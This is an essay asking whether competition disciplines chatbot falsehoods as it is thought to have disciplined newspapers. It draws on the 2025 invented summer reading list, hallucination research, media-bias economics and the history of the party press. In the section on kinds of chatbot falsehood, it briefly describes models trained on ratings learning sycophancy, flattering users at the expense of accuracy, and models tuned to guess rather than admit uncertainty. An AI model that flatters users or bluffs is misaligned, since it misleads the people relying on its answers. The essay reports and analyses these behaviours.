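# Does market competition discipline chatbot falsehoods as it did newspaper falsehoods?

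## What does it mean for a market to discipline falsehood?

Market discipline is pressure from customers and rivals, rather than from a court or regulator, for a producer to be accurate. Economists and lawyers have long credited it with keeping newspapers honest, reasoning that readers leave a paper that misleads them and competing papers gain by exposing its mistakes. Some now expect the same pressure to work on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions on any subject. But scholars dispute how well it worked even for newspapers, and chatbots reach their users very differently.

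In 2025, two newspapers printed a chatbot's falsehoods. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, was assembling a summer supplement for King Features, a syndicate that sells comics, columns and ready-made sections to newspapers. He asked a chatbot for a list of books. His list included *Tidewater*, a climate novel by Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*, a thriller by Andy Weir. Both novelists are real, but neither wrote the book listed. Buscaglia did not check. The Philadelphia Inquirer printed the supplement on 15 May and the Chicago Sun-Times on 18 May. Buscaglia said that more than half of the listed books were fake (Bauder, 2025, *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*).

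The printed version was exposed within two days of the Sunday edition. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* gives the times. On Monday evening a book blogger, Tina TBR, posted a photograph of the list. One of her followers shared it on the social network Bluesky at 6:04 the next morning, and at 8:44 an executive alerted the head of the paper's parent company, who thought the picture was a joke. At 10:46, 404 Media became the first other news outlet to expose the list, in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List*. The newspaper responded the same day with a news story and a statement, which *Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025) reprinted. The paper said it would not charge subscribers for the edition, would remove the section from its electronic version, and would label bought-in material from then on. King Features dropped Buscaglia. One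 of Miller's readers, an online subscriber, wrote that they would now have to think about whether to renew.

Luck played a part in this. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) reports that the same list had been in that paper's print and online editions since the Thursday, and that no one raised the alarm until the list had also reached a second city.

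The chatbot's answer drew less attention than the newspaper supplement because its only reader, Buscaglia, believed it. In an interview carried in IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*, he could not say whether he had used ChatGPT or Claude, so nobody could take the complaint to the right company. Other people had received invented books too. In 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI Hallucinated Books*, the reference librarian Eddie Kristan says requests for such books began when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in late 2022. Those borrowers did not know that an AI had made up their books, and nobody had sent them a correction. After the supplement appeared, people began asking Kristan for its titles as well, so news of the newspapers' error had not reached everyone either.

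### Four conditions

For market discipline to work on an error, four things have to be true.

1. Somebody notices the error. The Sun-Times has a paid Sunday circulation of about 51,000, and one reader who knew Allende's work was enough. A chatbot's answer depends on its single reader knowing better, and people often ask because they don't know.
2. Whoever notices can trace the error to its producer. A newspaper has its name on the front page. Buscaglia's forgotten chatbot fails at this point.
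3. The error costs that producer customers. The loss of audience or income that follows when a producer is known to have been wrong is a *reputational sanction*. The Sun-Times gave up the price of one edition, though a reader who talks about not renewing has not yet left.
4. Fixing the error is cheaper than leaving it. Deleting a section from an electronic edition costs very little. An invented book title sits on no page that an editor could delete, so the chatbot company has to change the model or the machinery around it.

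A company that cares only about income will repair an error when *n* × *t* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *n* is the chance that somebody notices the error, *t* is the chance that they can trace it, *L* is the income the company loses when both happen, and *C* is the cost of the repair. If either chance is close to zero, even a very large *L* is unlikely to justify the repair. A chatbot company would make this calculation for a whole class of errors, such as invented books, because no single answer is worth a repair. American judges use a similar rule for negligence, the Hand formula, under which a party is liable if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an injury times its size. But the Hand formula measures the harm to the victim, not the income the producer loses.

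### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training, much of it on people's ratings of alternative answers, turns those predictions into usable replies. To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many chatbots can also search the web first. The system then adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model generates its answer from those passages and what it learned in training. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers because the draw is partly random and the search may return different pages. Answers can also vary with small changes in wording and with what each person said earlier in the conversation.

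AI answers to the same question can differ substantially. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) found that, across 60,000 responses, two answers to the same request named a different first item 32% of the time. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, which changed its answer over time on whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that when 100 queries were run twice on phones and desktop computers in two American cities, the AI answers drew on a less stable set of sources than ordinary Google results did.

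It is less clear how much of this comes from the search and how much from the model. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's answering tool, points to the search: in smaller communities 74.8% of repeated answers were nearly identical when the tool had retrieved the same posts, and almost none were when it had retrieved different ones. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, who looked at several systems, found that search queries and cited sites left most of the disagreement unexplained. Either way, a newspaper reader with a complaint can point to a page that every other reader has, while a chatbot user may find that the next person to ask gets a different answer.

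### Three kinds of chatbot falsehood

The first kind is *invention*, in which the model makes a claim that no source contains, as with *Tidewater*. Researchers usually call this hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it to training and grading that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect a tenth of a point from guessing and nothing from saying "I don't know", so a developer who tunes it for high scores teaches it to guess. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. The paper therefore proposes changing how the main existing tests are scored.

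Whether that would be enough is contested. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews explanations of hallucination and includes a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid invention on every possible input. It also includes evidence that larger models have fairly good internal signals of their own uncertainty, which a developer could use. The fourth condition depends partly on this because it affects how much a repair would cost.

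The second kind is *repetition*, in which a chatbot passes on a falsehood that already exists online. In 2020 the journalist Ben Black published an April Fools' story on his local news site, claiming that the Welsh town of Cwmbran held a world record for its number of roundabouts. He changed the wording the same afternoon. Five years later, in the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, he described how Google's AI had presented the record as fact. Some repetitions disappear much sooner. When the media critic Margaret Sullivan wrongly said in a recorded conversation that the newspaper owner Patrick Soon-Shiong had attended Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, Google's AI repeated the error almost at once, citing the conversation. By the time Kennedy (2025) checked, in *Margaret Sullivan’s erroneous slip of the tongue*, the answer was right. Chatbots can also resist planted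 falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives to popular chatbots and search engines, and judged that the chatbots did surprisingly well.

The third kind, *slant*, is a departure from the truth towards what the audience or the owner prefers. An example of pressure from an owner came in September 2026, when the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov. On its first day, the chatbot contradicted several of President Trump's claims, for instance by answering that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. A day later it said that it could not answer such questions, according to the CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale, whose findings appear in Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). This is a borderline case of slant, because a refusal is not a false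 statement and a government chatbot does not depend on customers for its survival, but it shows how quickly a chatbot's answers can change for all users at once. Slant towards the audience can arise more ordinarily, through training. The people whose ratings shape a model tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and a model trained on those ratings can learn *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

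Market discipline works differently for each kind of falsehood. A user can often expose an invented claim with one search, because no other source confirms it. If the chatbot repeated a falsehood from a web page, the same search may seem to confirm it, because the page is still online. If the chatbot slanted its answer towards the user, the user may like the answer better for the slant, even though market discipline relies on customers to punish such errors.

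### The argument for relying on competition

The claim tested here comes from the legal scholar Jiawei Zhang. In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), Zhang argues that enough competition can mitigate, and sometimes resolve, the risks of harmful content, discrimination and misinformation in chatbot output. The claim does not cover privacy or copyright, because users may be glad to receive private facts or pirated text.

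Zhang's argument draws on the history of American media law. In the twentieth century the Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial public questions and to do so in a balanced way. It dropped the rule in 1987, after radio and television stations had multiplied. Zhang concludes from this and similar episodes that regulators tend to overrate the dangers of a new medium, and that they should first ask whether competition already does what a proposed rule would do. Zhang therefore rejects licences for chatbots and most bans on content, but accepts transparency duties and outside audits, which help users compare products.

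Zhang then separates two sorts of rivalry. *Internal competition* is rivalry among chatbots. Switching is easy because a dissatisfied ChatGPT user can open Gemini or Claude, and many people can regularly use more than one competing service, which is called *multi-homing*. Unlike a telephone network, a chatbot does not become more useful to one person merely because others use it, so nobody has to stay with one because other people do.

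Zhang thinks a large user base gives a chatbot less of an advantage than it gives a search engine. In both markets, more users bring more data, which improves the product and attracts more users, and this loop could let the leader pull away. But chatbot developers train their models largely on public text, which they can collect without having any users. According to Zhang, people who would never notice a slightly worse ranking of search results can also easily tell a better chatbot from a worse one. The market doesn't need many competitors either. The Commission once judged two wireline internet providers enough to keep each other in check, and Zhang counted more than ten rivals to ChatGPT in early 2024.

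Public rankings show how models compete. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from different models, and their votes continually update the ranking. Zhang notes that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 there in March 2024 and that a Google model was in first place by mid-November. Finally, Zhang cites steps that OpenAI has taken without a legal order. It warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, asks for details when they mark an answer as bad, and has published a long report on its model's risks and its efforts to reduce them. Zhang reads these steps as a sign that companies already feel market pressure to reduce errors.

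*External competition* is between chatbots and every other source of information, from search engines to television and print. Users can check a chatbot's answers against these sources. Zhang gives the example of an American law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article from March 2018. No such article exists, and a sceptical reader could easily find that out. Zhang also cites research showing that traffic to untrustworthy sites rose sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic, while most people still relied on established outlets. Another study found that readers were more suspicious of headlines they attributed to AI, including true ones. Zhang adds that people use chatbots privately, one to one, so a false answer does little harm to society unless the user passes it on, as Buscaglia did. Zhang would make users responsible for checking answers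 they pass on.

People may come to rely on a good chatbot and stop checking its answers. Zhang sees nothing wrong with loyalty to a product that has earned it, and expects the more critical customers to leave if quality falls. This argument depends partly on competition, and Zhang supports antitrust measures out of concern that the high fixed cost of building models may concentrate the market. It also depends on users. Companies will attend to the risks, Zhang writes, only as long as "critical users can recognize the output degradation". Zhang holds that it is enough if some users meet this standard, and they need not be perfectly rational. A footnote to that sentence cites work by the competition scholars Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi on when a search engine can let its quality slip. Their answer depends on network effects, how hard it is to switch, and whether users can accurately judge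 the difference in quality.

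## How could competition make news outlets more truthful?

Zhang's argument depends on users being able to tell when answers get worse. Newspaper readers often can't, because they buy a paper to learn things they could not find out themselves. A reader in Ohio, for example, could not have checked the conflicting reports of a battle that American troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in late 2003. Fox News reported that the troops had killed at least 54 Iraqis. The New York Times wrote "as many as 54" and added that Iraqis disputed the figure. Al Jazeera reported that the only corpses at the city's hospital were those of civilians.

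In *Media Bias and Reputation*, the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) start from these three reports and argue that such a reader decides which outlet to trust by judging whether its report fits what the reader already believes. This can be rational. Poor sources contradict the truth more often than good ones do, so a reader who feels sure of the truth will expect contradictions to come mostly from poor sources. For example, if a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks that very unlikely will conclude that the paper probably has poor information.

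### A reader who cannot check

The simplest version of the model has one outlet and one question with two possible answers, R and its opposite. A good outlet always knows the truth and reports it. An ordinary outlet investigates, gets a finding that is right more often than not, and can then print either answer. Readers don't know which kind of outlet they have, and the more likely they think it is to be good, the more it earns in the future.

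Suppose a reader gives R a probability of 0.8. Half of all outlets are good, and the other half are right 60% of the time. Suppose also, for now, that every outlet prints what it finds. A good outlet will then report R with probability 0.8. An ordinary outlet will report R either because R is true and it got the answer right (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48) or because R is false and it got the answer wrong (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08), which makes 0.56 in all. The reader can now work backwards from the report to the outlet:

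- after a report of R, the chance that the outlet is good is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.56), or 0.59;
- after a report of the opposite, it is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.44), or 0.31.

An editor who has careful evidence against R would therefore damage the paper's reputation by printing that evidence, and is tempted to print R instead. This temptation arises even though the reader wants the truth and the editor wants only to look accurate.

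Ordinary outlets won't always print R, because if they did, any outlet that printed the opposite would have to be a good one, and printing the opposite would become the way to impress readers. In equilibrium, an ordinary outlet prints R exactly as often as a good one does, so neither report changes the reader's opinion of it. In the example, the ordinary outlet has to raise its reports of R from 56 in every hundred to 80, which it does by misreporting 24 of the 44 findings that go against R, or 55% of them.

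An outlet may itself lose by withholding findings that look implausible. Readers would pay more for honest reports, and Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that when good outlets are rare enough, an ordinary outlet would earn more if it were forced to tell the truth. *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a later survey by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), attributes the problem to a lack of commitment. An editor can promise to print every finding, but has a reason to break the promise whenever a finding looks implausible.

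### What feedback changes

*Feedback* is later evidence that shows the audience whether a report was true. Suppose it shows that R was false. Good outlets are never wrong, so the outlet that printed R must be ordinary. The chance that the outlet that printed the opposite is good rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.6), or about 0.63.

The editor has to choose before knowing any of this. Suppose the editor began with an open mind about R and, after investigating, thinks R is 60% likely to be false. If the truth is certain to come out, printing the finding gives a 60% chance of a reputation of 0.63 and a 40% chance of zero, an average of about 0.38. Printing R reverses those odds, for an average of about 0.25. So the editor does better by reporting honestly if the truth is certain to come out, but not if it never does. If income rises in proportion to reputation, the break-even point in this example is a 69%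 chance that the truth comes out. Below that, some misreporting survives, and it becomes more common as the chance falls.

That figure is high, but it falls quickly as ordinary outlets become more accurate. The table shows the same calculation for ordinary outlets that are right 90% of the time, with the same reader and open-minded editor.

| | Ordinary outlets right 60% of the time | Ordinary outlets right 90% of the time |
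|---|---|---|
| Chance that the outlet is good after it reports R | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Chance that the outlet is good after it reports the opposite | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Share of findings against R that it misreports without feedback | 55% | 23% |
| Chance of feedback at which honesty starts to pay | 69% | 17% |

The right-hand column is closer to what Gentzkow and Shapiro had in mind. They assume that an ordinary outlet's accuracy is higher than the reader's confidence in R, so that its reports are worth reading, and that the editor's own starting view is not too strong. The second assumption matters because feedback does much less to discipline an outlet that shares its readers' mistake than one that knows better. An editor at the 60% outlet who shared the reader's starting confidence of 0.8 would still think R 73% likely after a finding against it, and would print R in good faith however certain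 the feedback.

The model predicts little bias when readers soon learn the truth, and weather forecasts fit this prediction. When forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. But people might also insist on accurate forecasts because they act on them. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore looked at a subject where readers have strong feelings but little at stake, the American football predictions of the New York Times sports editor from 1994 to 2000. After adjusting for the betting odds, they found that the editor picked the New York Giants more often than the average team and the New York Jets less often. Boston Globe writers somewhat favoured their local team over the average team, though it was not the team they favoured most.

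The evidence from financial analysts is more ambiguous. Their profit forecasts are more optimistic for companies with volatile earnings, where a bad forecast is harder to recognise. The model would predict this, but the researcher who found the pattern proposed instead that analysts flatter such companies to get private information from them. Gentzkow and colleagues also count election results among the subjects with quick feedback. They contrast these with climate change and the effect of government spending on economic growth, where a reader may wait decades for an answer or never get a clear one.

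### How a rival supplies feedback

Few readers learn firsthand what happened in Samarra, and the rest can learn it only from another outlet. Gentzkow and Shapiro model this by having one outlet break the story and the others follow it up. The followers discover the truth and publish it, and each reader chooses one follow-up or none. Each extra follower makes a reader more likely to see a follow-up and learn the truth, which lowers the first outlet's incentive to misreport. In the example with 60% accuracy, if the truth came out by itself a fifth of the time, follow-ups would have to reach about 61% of readers in the remaining cases before the first outlet did better by reporting honestly.

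In the model, the followers tell the truth rather than please the reader because they know the truth for certain. An ordinary outlet that is certain of the truth can look exactly like a good one by reporting it, so it has nothing to gain from misreporting and would risk exposure. The assumption of certainty is generous, because reporters who chase somebody else's story often know less than the reporter who broke it. Three large news organisations covered Samarra without settling who had died. Followers who have only an uncertain finding of their own face the same temptation as the first outlet to please the reader.

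The result also requires outlets to have separate owners. Suppose one company owns every outlet, and its outlets are either all good or all ordinary. If one contradicts another, readers can infer that they are all ordinary, because good outlets don't make mistakes. The company therefore has every outlet confirm the first report, whether or not it is true, so ten outlets give readers no more feedback than one. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that this depends on the outlets being of equal quality. If they differ, the outcome depends on how much the owner cares about each one's reputation.

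Besides protecting its own reputation, a news outlet may want to damage a competitor's in order to gain customers. If readers cannot verify its accusations, it has a motive to make false ones. The same motive is useful when proof is expensive to gather but convincing, because the outlet will pay to expose a competitor's errors and won't bother to confirm its accurate reports.

A correction affects an outlet only if the outlet's readers hear of it. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, therefore distinguish two kinds of competition. Outlets compete in the product market if customers would switch between them. They compete in the information market if they cover the same events and at least some customers learn what both have reported. The Boston Globe and the Los Angeles Times hardly compete for readers, but a fact one of them prints can reach the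 other's readers through television or word of mouth.

In 2004 CBS News broadcast a report on President George W. Bush's service in the National Guard that relied on forged documents. Conservative bloggers pointed out the forgery. Few CBS viewers read those blogs, but ABC and other large outlets picked up the story, and CBS eventually apologised on air, where even its most loyal viewers could hear it. An outlet with a tiny audience can thus discipline one with a huge audience, provided that an outlet with a large audience repeats what it says. Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude that the usual measures of concentration, which add up market shares, are the wrong ones for news.

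Competition does less to make outlets truthful when each reader sticks to one outlet. Gentzkow and Shapiro consider two equal camps with opposite beliefs, in which each person reads a single outlet. In one possible outcome, each camp has its own outlet, which slants its reports towards that camp as a monopolist would. In another, an outlet has equal numbers of readers from both camps and reports honestly, because whatever it prints will raise its standing with one half and lower it with the other. The model does not determine which outcome will occur.

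The same paper tests competition directly using local television in 58 American markets during the month before the 2000 presidential election. It measures bias by how far a station departed from giving George W. Bush and Al Gore equal speaking time. Each additional station with local news was associated with a drop in bias of about a third of a standard deviation, and the result held after adjusting for region, population and income. This evidence is suggestive at best, because equal time is not the same as accuracy and the number of stations alone explained only about 8% of the differences between markets.

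### Pressure on the supply of news

The reputation model concerns outlets that slant their reporting towards their readers' beliefs. Distortion can also begin with a government, an owner or a newsroom that doesn't want to spend money on reporting. Gentzkow and Shapiro are more confident that competition helps in these cases, and they describe three ways it can.

Competition can make news outlets more truthful by protecting their independence. An outlet is *captured* when a government, owner or advertiser controls what it says, and capture is harder when there are more outlets to control. In 2004 CBS agreed to a Pentagon request to hold back photographs it had of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. It broadcast them when it learned that the New Yorker was about to publish some of them.

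Competition can also help because outlets have different motives. In the 1870s the New York Sun revealed that a company called Crédit Mobilier had bribed members of Congress, most of them Republicans. Democratic papers covered the scandal at length. Republican papers called it a lie, and for the first few weeks their readers were much less likely to learn the main facts. But many people at the time read more than one paper and could piece the story together. Eventually the Republican papers printed as many of the key facts as the Democratic ones, presumably because their editors realised that readers would find out anyway.

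A theorem shows that a person who sees every source's report will learn the truth if, whatever the truth is, at least one source wants it known. Seeing every report is a strong condition. Related results show only that beliefs become accurate as the number of sources grows large, not that three sources are always better than two.

Competition can also make outlets spend more on finding things out. Imagine a town with a single newspaper. On a day when it prints no important story, readers cannot tell whether nothing happened or the editor didn't pay anyone to look. The paper can therefore save money by not looking, without hurting its reputation. If a second paper always finds the story when there is one, readers can see when the first paper has missed it. Gentzkow and Shapiro use this to explain why papers have spent so heavily on being first with news that everyone else can copy the next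 day. Papers have raced schooners out to meet incoming ships, bribed postal riders and shot down each other's carrier pigeons.

The argument that racing to report first makes outlets more truthful assumes that whatever makes an outlet fast, such as skilled reporters and many contacts, also makes it accurate. That is plausible, but an editor rushing to publish first may skip a check. Competition for customers also reduces the profits that pay for reporters, and economists since Adam Smith have disagreed about whether competition raises or lowers investment in quality. Gentzkow and Shapiro accept that this effect could go either way. Their narrower claim is that a second source of news gives readers something to compare the first with.

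### Where competition does not help

According to the 2008 essay, however, extra outlets add very little if they all rely on the same sources or reprint the same agency copy, and a single newspaper that consulted many sources could do better than a dozen that shared one. In the case of the invented summer reading list, neither newspaper was a check on the other because both had bought the same supplement.

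Competition also gives people more of what they want, which is not always accuracy. Some readers want their beliefs confirmed, and some people follow slanted news for entertainment. The essay's example is the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose listeners would probably not have left him because CNN showed that he was one-sided. Competition may also leave voters uninformed without anyone broadcasting anything false. A single voter gains almost nothing from understanding the budget, even though everyone gains if voters in general do, so competing stations may show car chases instead. Gentzkow and Shapiro still doubt that a regulator would do better, since viewers can switch off informative programmes and governments have the most reason to interfere when the truth matters most.

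In an interview for Chicago Booth's *Competition and truth in the market for news*, Gentzkow says that if Fox News leaned conservative "by making things up", competition would serve as a check. Invention is the kind of falsehood that rivals can most easily punish, since no other outlet will have the story. Repeated falsehoods are harder to punish because rivals may have copied the same mistake. Whether competition punishes slant depends on why readers chose the outlet. People who choose a like-minded outlet because they think it more accurate can be put off by proof that it isn't, while people who choose it for comfort or fun will stay. Considering the theory as a whole, Gentzkow and colleagues conclude that the effects of competition on bias and on readers' welfare are "in general ambiguous".

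Both Gentzkow and Shapiro papers cite resignations as evidence that exposure of false reporting hurts news outlets. Two top editors left the New York Times after its reporter Jayson Blair was found to have fabricated stories, and several people lost their jobs at CBS over the forged documents. These cases show that news companies were afraid of losing their audience's trust, but not how many readers or viewers left.

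### Reputation as a bond

Economists explained why honesty can be profitable well before anyone applied the idea to news. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) assume that buyers cannot judge a product before buying it, but discover its quality as soon as they use it and immediately tell all other buyers. A seller who cheats once can therefore never again sell anything that buyers must take on trust. This threat deters cheating only if the future sales would be profitable. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making an honest product, the seller gives up no profit by losing those sales.

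A seller has a financial reason to stay honest only if its price is above cost, because otherwise it has no future profits to lose. It compares the profit from one round of cheating with the value today of all the honest profits it would give up. At an interest rate of 5% between one purchase and the next, cheating pays only if a single round of it earns more than 21 times the profit of an honest round. These profits attract new firms. Because customers distrust unusually low prices, the firms compete by spending on things that would be worthless if they lost their good name, such as a famous logo or years of advertising. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral. A newspaper's reputation is collateral of this kind, which the paper forfeits if readers catch it cheating.

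Competition can therefore both strengthen and weaken market discipline. In the repair rule *n* × *t* × *L* > *C*, rivals raise *n*, the chance that somebody notices an error. But if they also drive prices down to cost, they lower *L*, the income the producer stands to lose.

For the bond to work, buyers must also know who made the product. If they don't, a bad product harms the reputation of everyone in the trade, and its maker bears only a fraction of the harm. The seller must also expect to stay in business, because no premium is large enough to restrain a firm that everyone knows is about to close. A growing firm needs a smaller premium because it has more to lose, and by the same reasoning a shrinking newspaper needs a larger one.

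Klein and Leffler also doubt that reputation will keep sellers honest when they can produce more shoddy goods at almost no extra cost. Their example is money, which costs next to nothing to print. Newspaper and chatbot text is also cheap to reproduce. But the danger is smaller than with money, because a publisher cannot sell unlimited copies without cutting the price, which limits the gain from one round of cheating.

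### Goods that buyers cannot judge even after use

All of this assumes that buyers eventually learn how good a product is. Economists sort products by when that happens. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can judge by looking, and wine, which has to be drunk first. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added *credence goods*, which buyers cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the standard case. After a repair, the driver can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

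Karni restated the argument nearly half a century later, with Chiu, in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020). They trace the problem to the seller having expertise that the customer lacks, and to it being cheaper to have the same person diagnose and fix the fault. The seller can then recommend more work than the job needs. Going to a second garage is only a partial remedy, because a second opinion takes time and money and the second mechanic has the same temptation. In their model of two competing suppliers, no equilibrium is free of fraud. But they assume that customers choose at random which supplier to visit first, which rules out reputation, so the proof leaves open how much a good name might help.

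Field studies suggest that knowledgeable customers get better treatment. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their families did. In Athens, taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the way. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) worked out the conditions under which competition can remove such fraud. One of these conditions is that the customer can at least verify which service the seller provided.

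Unlike a mechanic who sells unnecessary repairs, a newspaper that prints a report readers can't check can gain by saving the money an investigation would cost, or by winning the good opinion of readers who like what it says. In the reputation model, a credence good is a report for which feedback never comes, and the model predicts the most bias in such reports.

Readers can't fully verify much of the news themselves. They can find out whether an outlet was right about tomorrow's weather or Saturday's football score, but not about the death toll in a distant battle, unless another outlet investigates. Even a thorough investigation may not establish a politician's motives or the effect of a tax cut on growth.

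Chatbot answers divide in a similar way. A user soon finds out whether a recipe works or a shop is open, but finds it much harder to tell whether a summary left out the most important point of a long document, or whether a pension plan was the best one available. Medical advice can be like the mechanic's new part, because the patient gets better and never learns whether the treatment was necessary. The class also depends on who is asking. A librarian can check in a minute what a borrower would take on trust. A rival or fact-checker who publishes the correct answer can turn a credence good into one that ordinary readers can judge.

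Readers might also judge the parts of a newspaper they can't check by the parts they can. Klein and Leffler note that when a firm sells many products and customers punish all of them for a fault in one, the firm risks its whole reputation on each product. A paper that gets a neighbour's name wrong may then lose some trust in its foreign news. But the publisher also knows which facts readers can check, and can be careful only with those.

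## Did competition make newspapers accurate in practice?

Among daily papers in large American cities that covered politics, 89% openly supported a party in 1870, but only 38% did in 1920. The number of newspapers in the country grew greatly over those fifty years, so historians and economists often cite the period as evidence that competition makes newspapers better. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin documented the change and tried to explain it in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (2006).

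### The decline of the party press

Trade directories listed each daily as Republican, Democratic or independent, based on the paper's own description. In a sample of 152 cities, independents rose from 11% of dailies in 1870 to 62% in 1920, and from 26% of circulation to 73%. Without papers that called themselves "independent Republican" or "independent Democratic", the share of dailies rose only to 40%. Papers could also call themselves independent without changing what they printed. The journalist David Lawrence complained in 1928 that newspapers always answered "independent" when a directory asked about their politics.

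The three economists also searched scanned newspapers, mostly from small towns, for "slander", a word that party papers used to dismiss accusations against their own side. To allow for changes in the amount of newsprint, they compared its frequency with that of a neutral word, "January". In the 1850s "slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as "January", and by the 1920s about a thirtieth as often. The frequency of "honest", which papers used to defend their own politicians, fell by about half between the late nineteenth century and the 1920s. Its frequency in books had also fallen, but some fifty years earlier.

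Finally, they compared how newspapers covered two scandals that embarrassed Republican administrations fifty years apart: the Crédit Mobilier bribery affair of 1872 and Teapot Dome, in which President Harding's interior secretary took a bribe for leasing out the navy's oil reserves. They coded the coverage in 17 newspapers for each scandal.

In September 1872, papers loyal to President Grant used "lie" or a synonym an average of 1.6 times in the first two paragraphs of an article, compared with 0.3 times in Democratic and anti-Grant papers. That month, four of the eight loyal papers never reported the existence of the letter at the centre of the scandal, and the other four took about two weeks to report it. By the 1920s such language had almost vanished from news stories, but party papers still left things out. The Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about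 the Teapot Dome lease for more than two weeks after the Wall Street News reported it.

Competition had therefore given readers of the party papers an alternative more than it had reformed those papers. A Republican editor in 1922 could still leave out a story, but by then most people in cities could buy an independent paper that would print it.

None of the three measures captures accuracy. A newspaper can report in sober language that a bridge has collapsed when it hasn't. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin's theory also leaves out fabrication, by assuming that newspapers can suppress stories but not invent them.

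### Competition, cheap paper or advertising?

Their model explains why it is hard to tell what caused the change. Suppose a newspaper has a story that would hurt its own party. Printing it earns *C* × (*a* − *c*), where *C* is the number of extra people who buy the newspaper when it has real news, *a* is the advertising income from each reader, and *c* is the cost of printing a copy. If the story would sell 10,000 more copies and each brings in half a cent more than it costs, the newspaper earns an extra $50. The owner will bury the story only if protecting the party is worth more than that to them.

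Cheaper newsprint lowers *c*, more advertising raises *a*, and competition raises *C*, because readers with a choice can go to whichever paper has the story. All three changes happened over the same period. By 1910 newsprint cost about a fifth of what it had in 1870. Advertising grew from half of newspapers' income in 1880 to 64% in 1910. The share of cities with three or more dailies rose from 31% in 1870 to 55% in 1920. Because the three terms act together in the formula, any of them could have reduced partisanship, and Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin accept that they cannot say which mattered most.

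Their own figures suggest that competition was never very strong. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl index, the sum of firms' squared market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 5,000 for two equal firms. The average American city scored 6,916 in 1870 and 5,833 in 1920, so even in 1920 it was more concentrated than a city with two equal papers. The timing also fits poorly with competition as the cause. The independents' share of dailies made one of its two big jumps in the 1910s, from 45% to 62%, while the total number of papers in the sample fell by a tenth. Nearly all of that jump came from party papers that changed their label. However, the surviving papers shared readers more evenly than before, so competition in that sense had not weakened.

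City growth provides a little more evidence. The independents gained most where population grew fastest, but growth accounts for only about a third of their gains. Larger cities have more advertising as well as more newspapers, so even that third may not be due to competition alone.

*Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova 2009) found direct evidence that advertising encouraged independence, using data on about 7,300 papers from 1880 to 1885. Papers were more likely to be independent where advertisers paid more per reader, and the same was true of newly founded papers. To check that advertising was the cause, Petrova used local restrictions on outdoor advertising, which made newspaper space more valuable for reasons unrelated to politics. Towns began to adopt these restrictions after an advertiser caused a scandal in 1873 by painting the name of a patent medicine on a rock near Niagara Falls. In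 Massachusetts, where Petrova could trace the by-laws, higher advertising rates due to the restrictions also went with more independence.

Political money discouraged independence. City councils paid friendly papers to print new laws, and Brooklyn set aside up to $100,000 for four party papers. Independent papers were rarer in county capitals, where such contracts were easiest to get, and in presidential election years. Petrova describes the main difference between party and independent papers as who controlled them, rather than how biased they were. Advertising thus helped newspapers escape party control, but it is less clear that they left their parties to win over readers. Independent dailies sold more copies than party dailies, but independent weeklies sold fewer than party weeklies.

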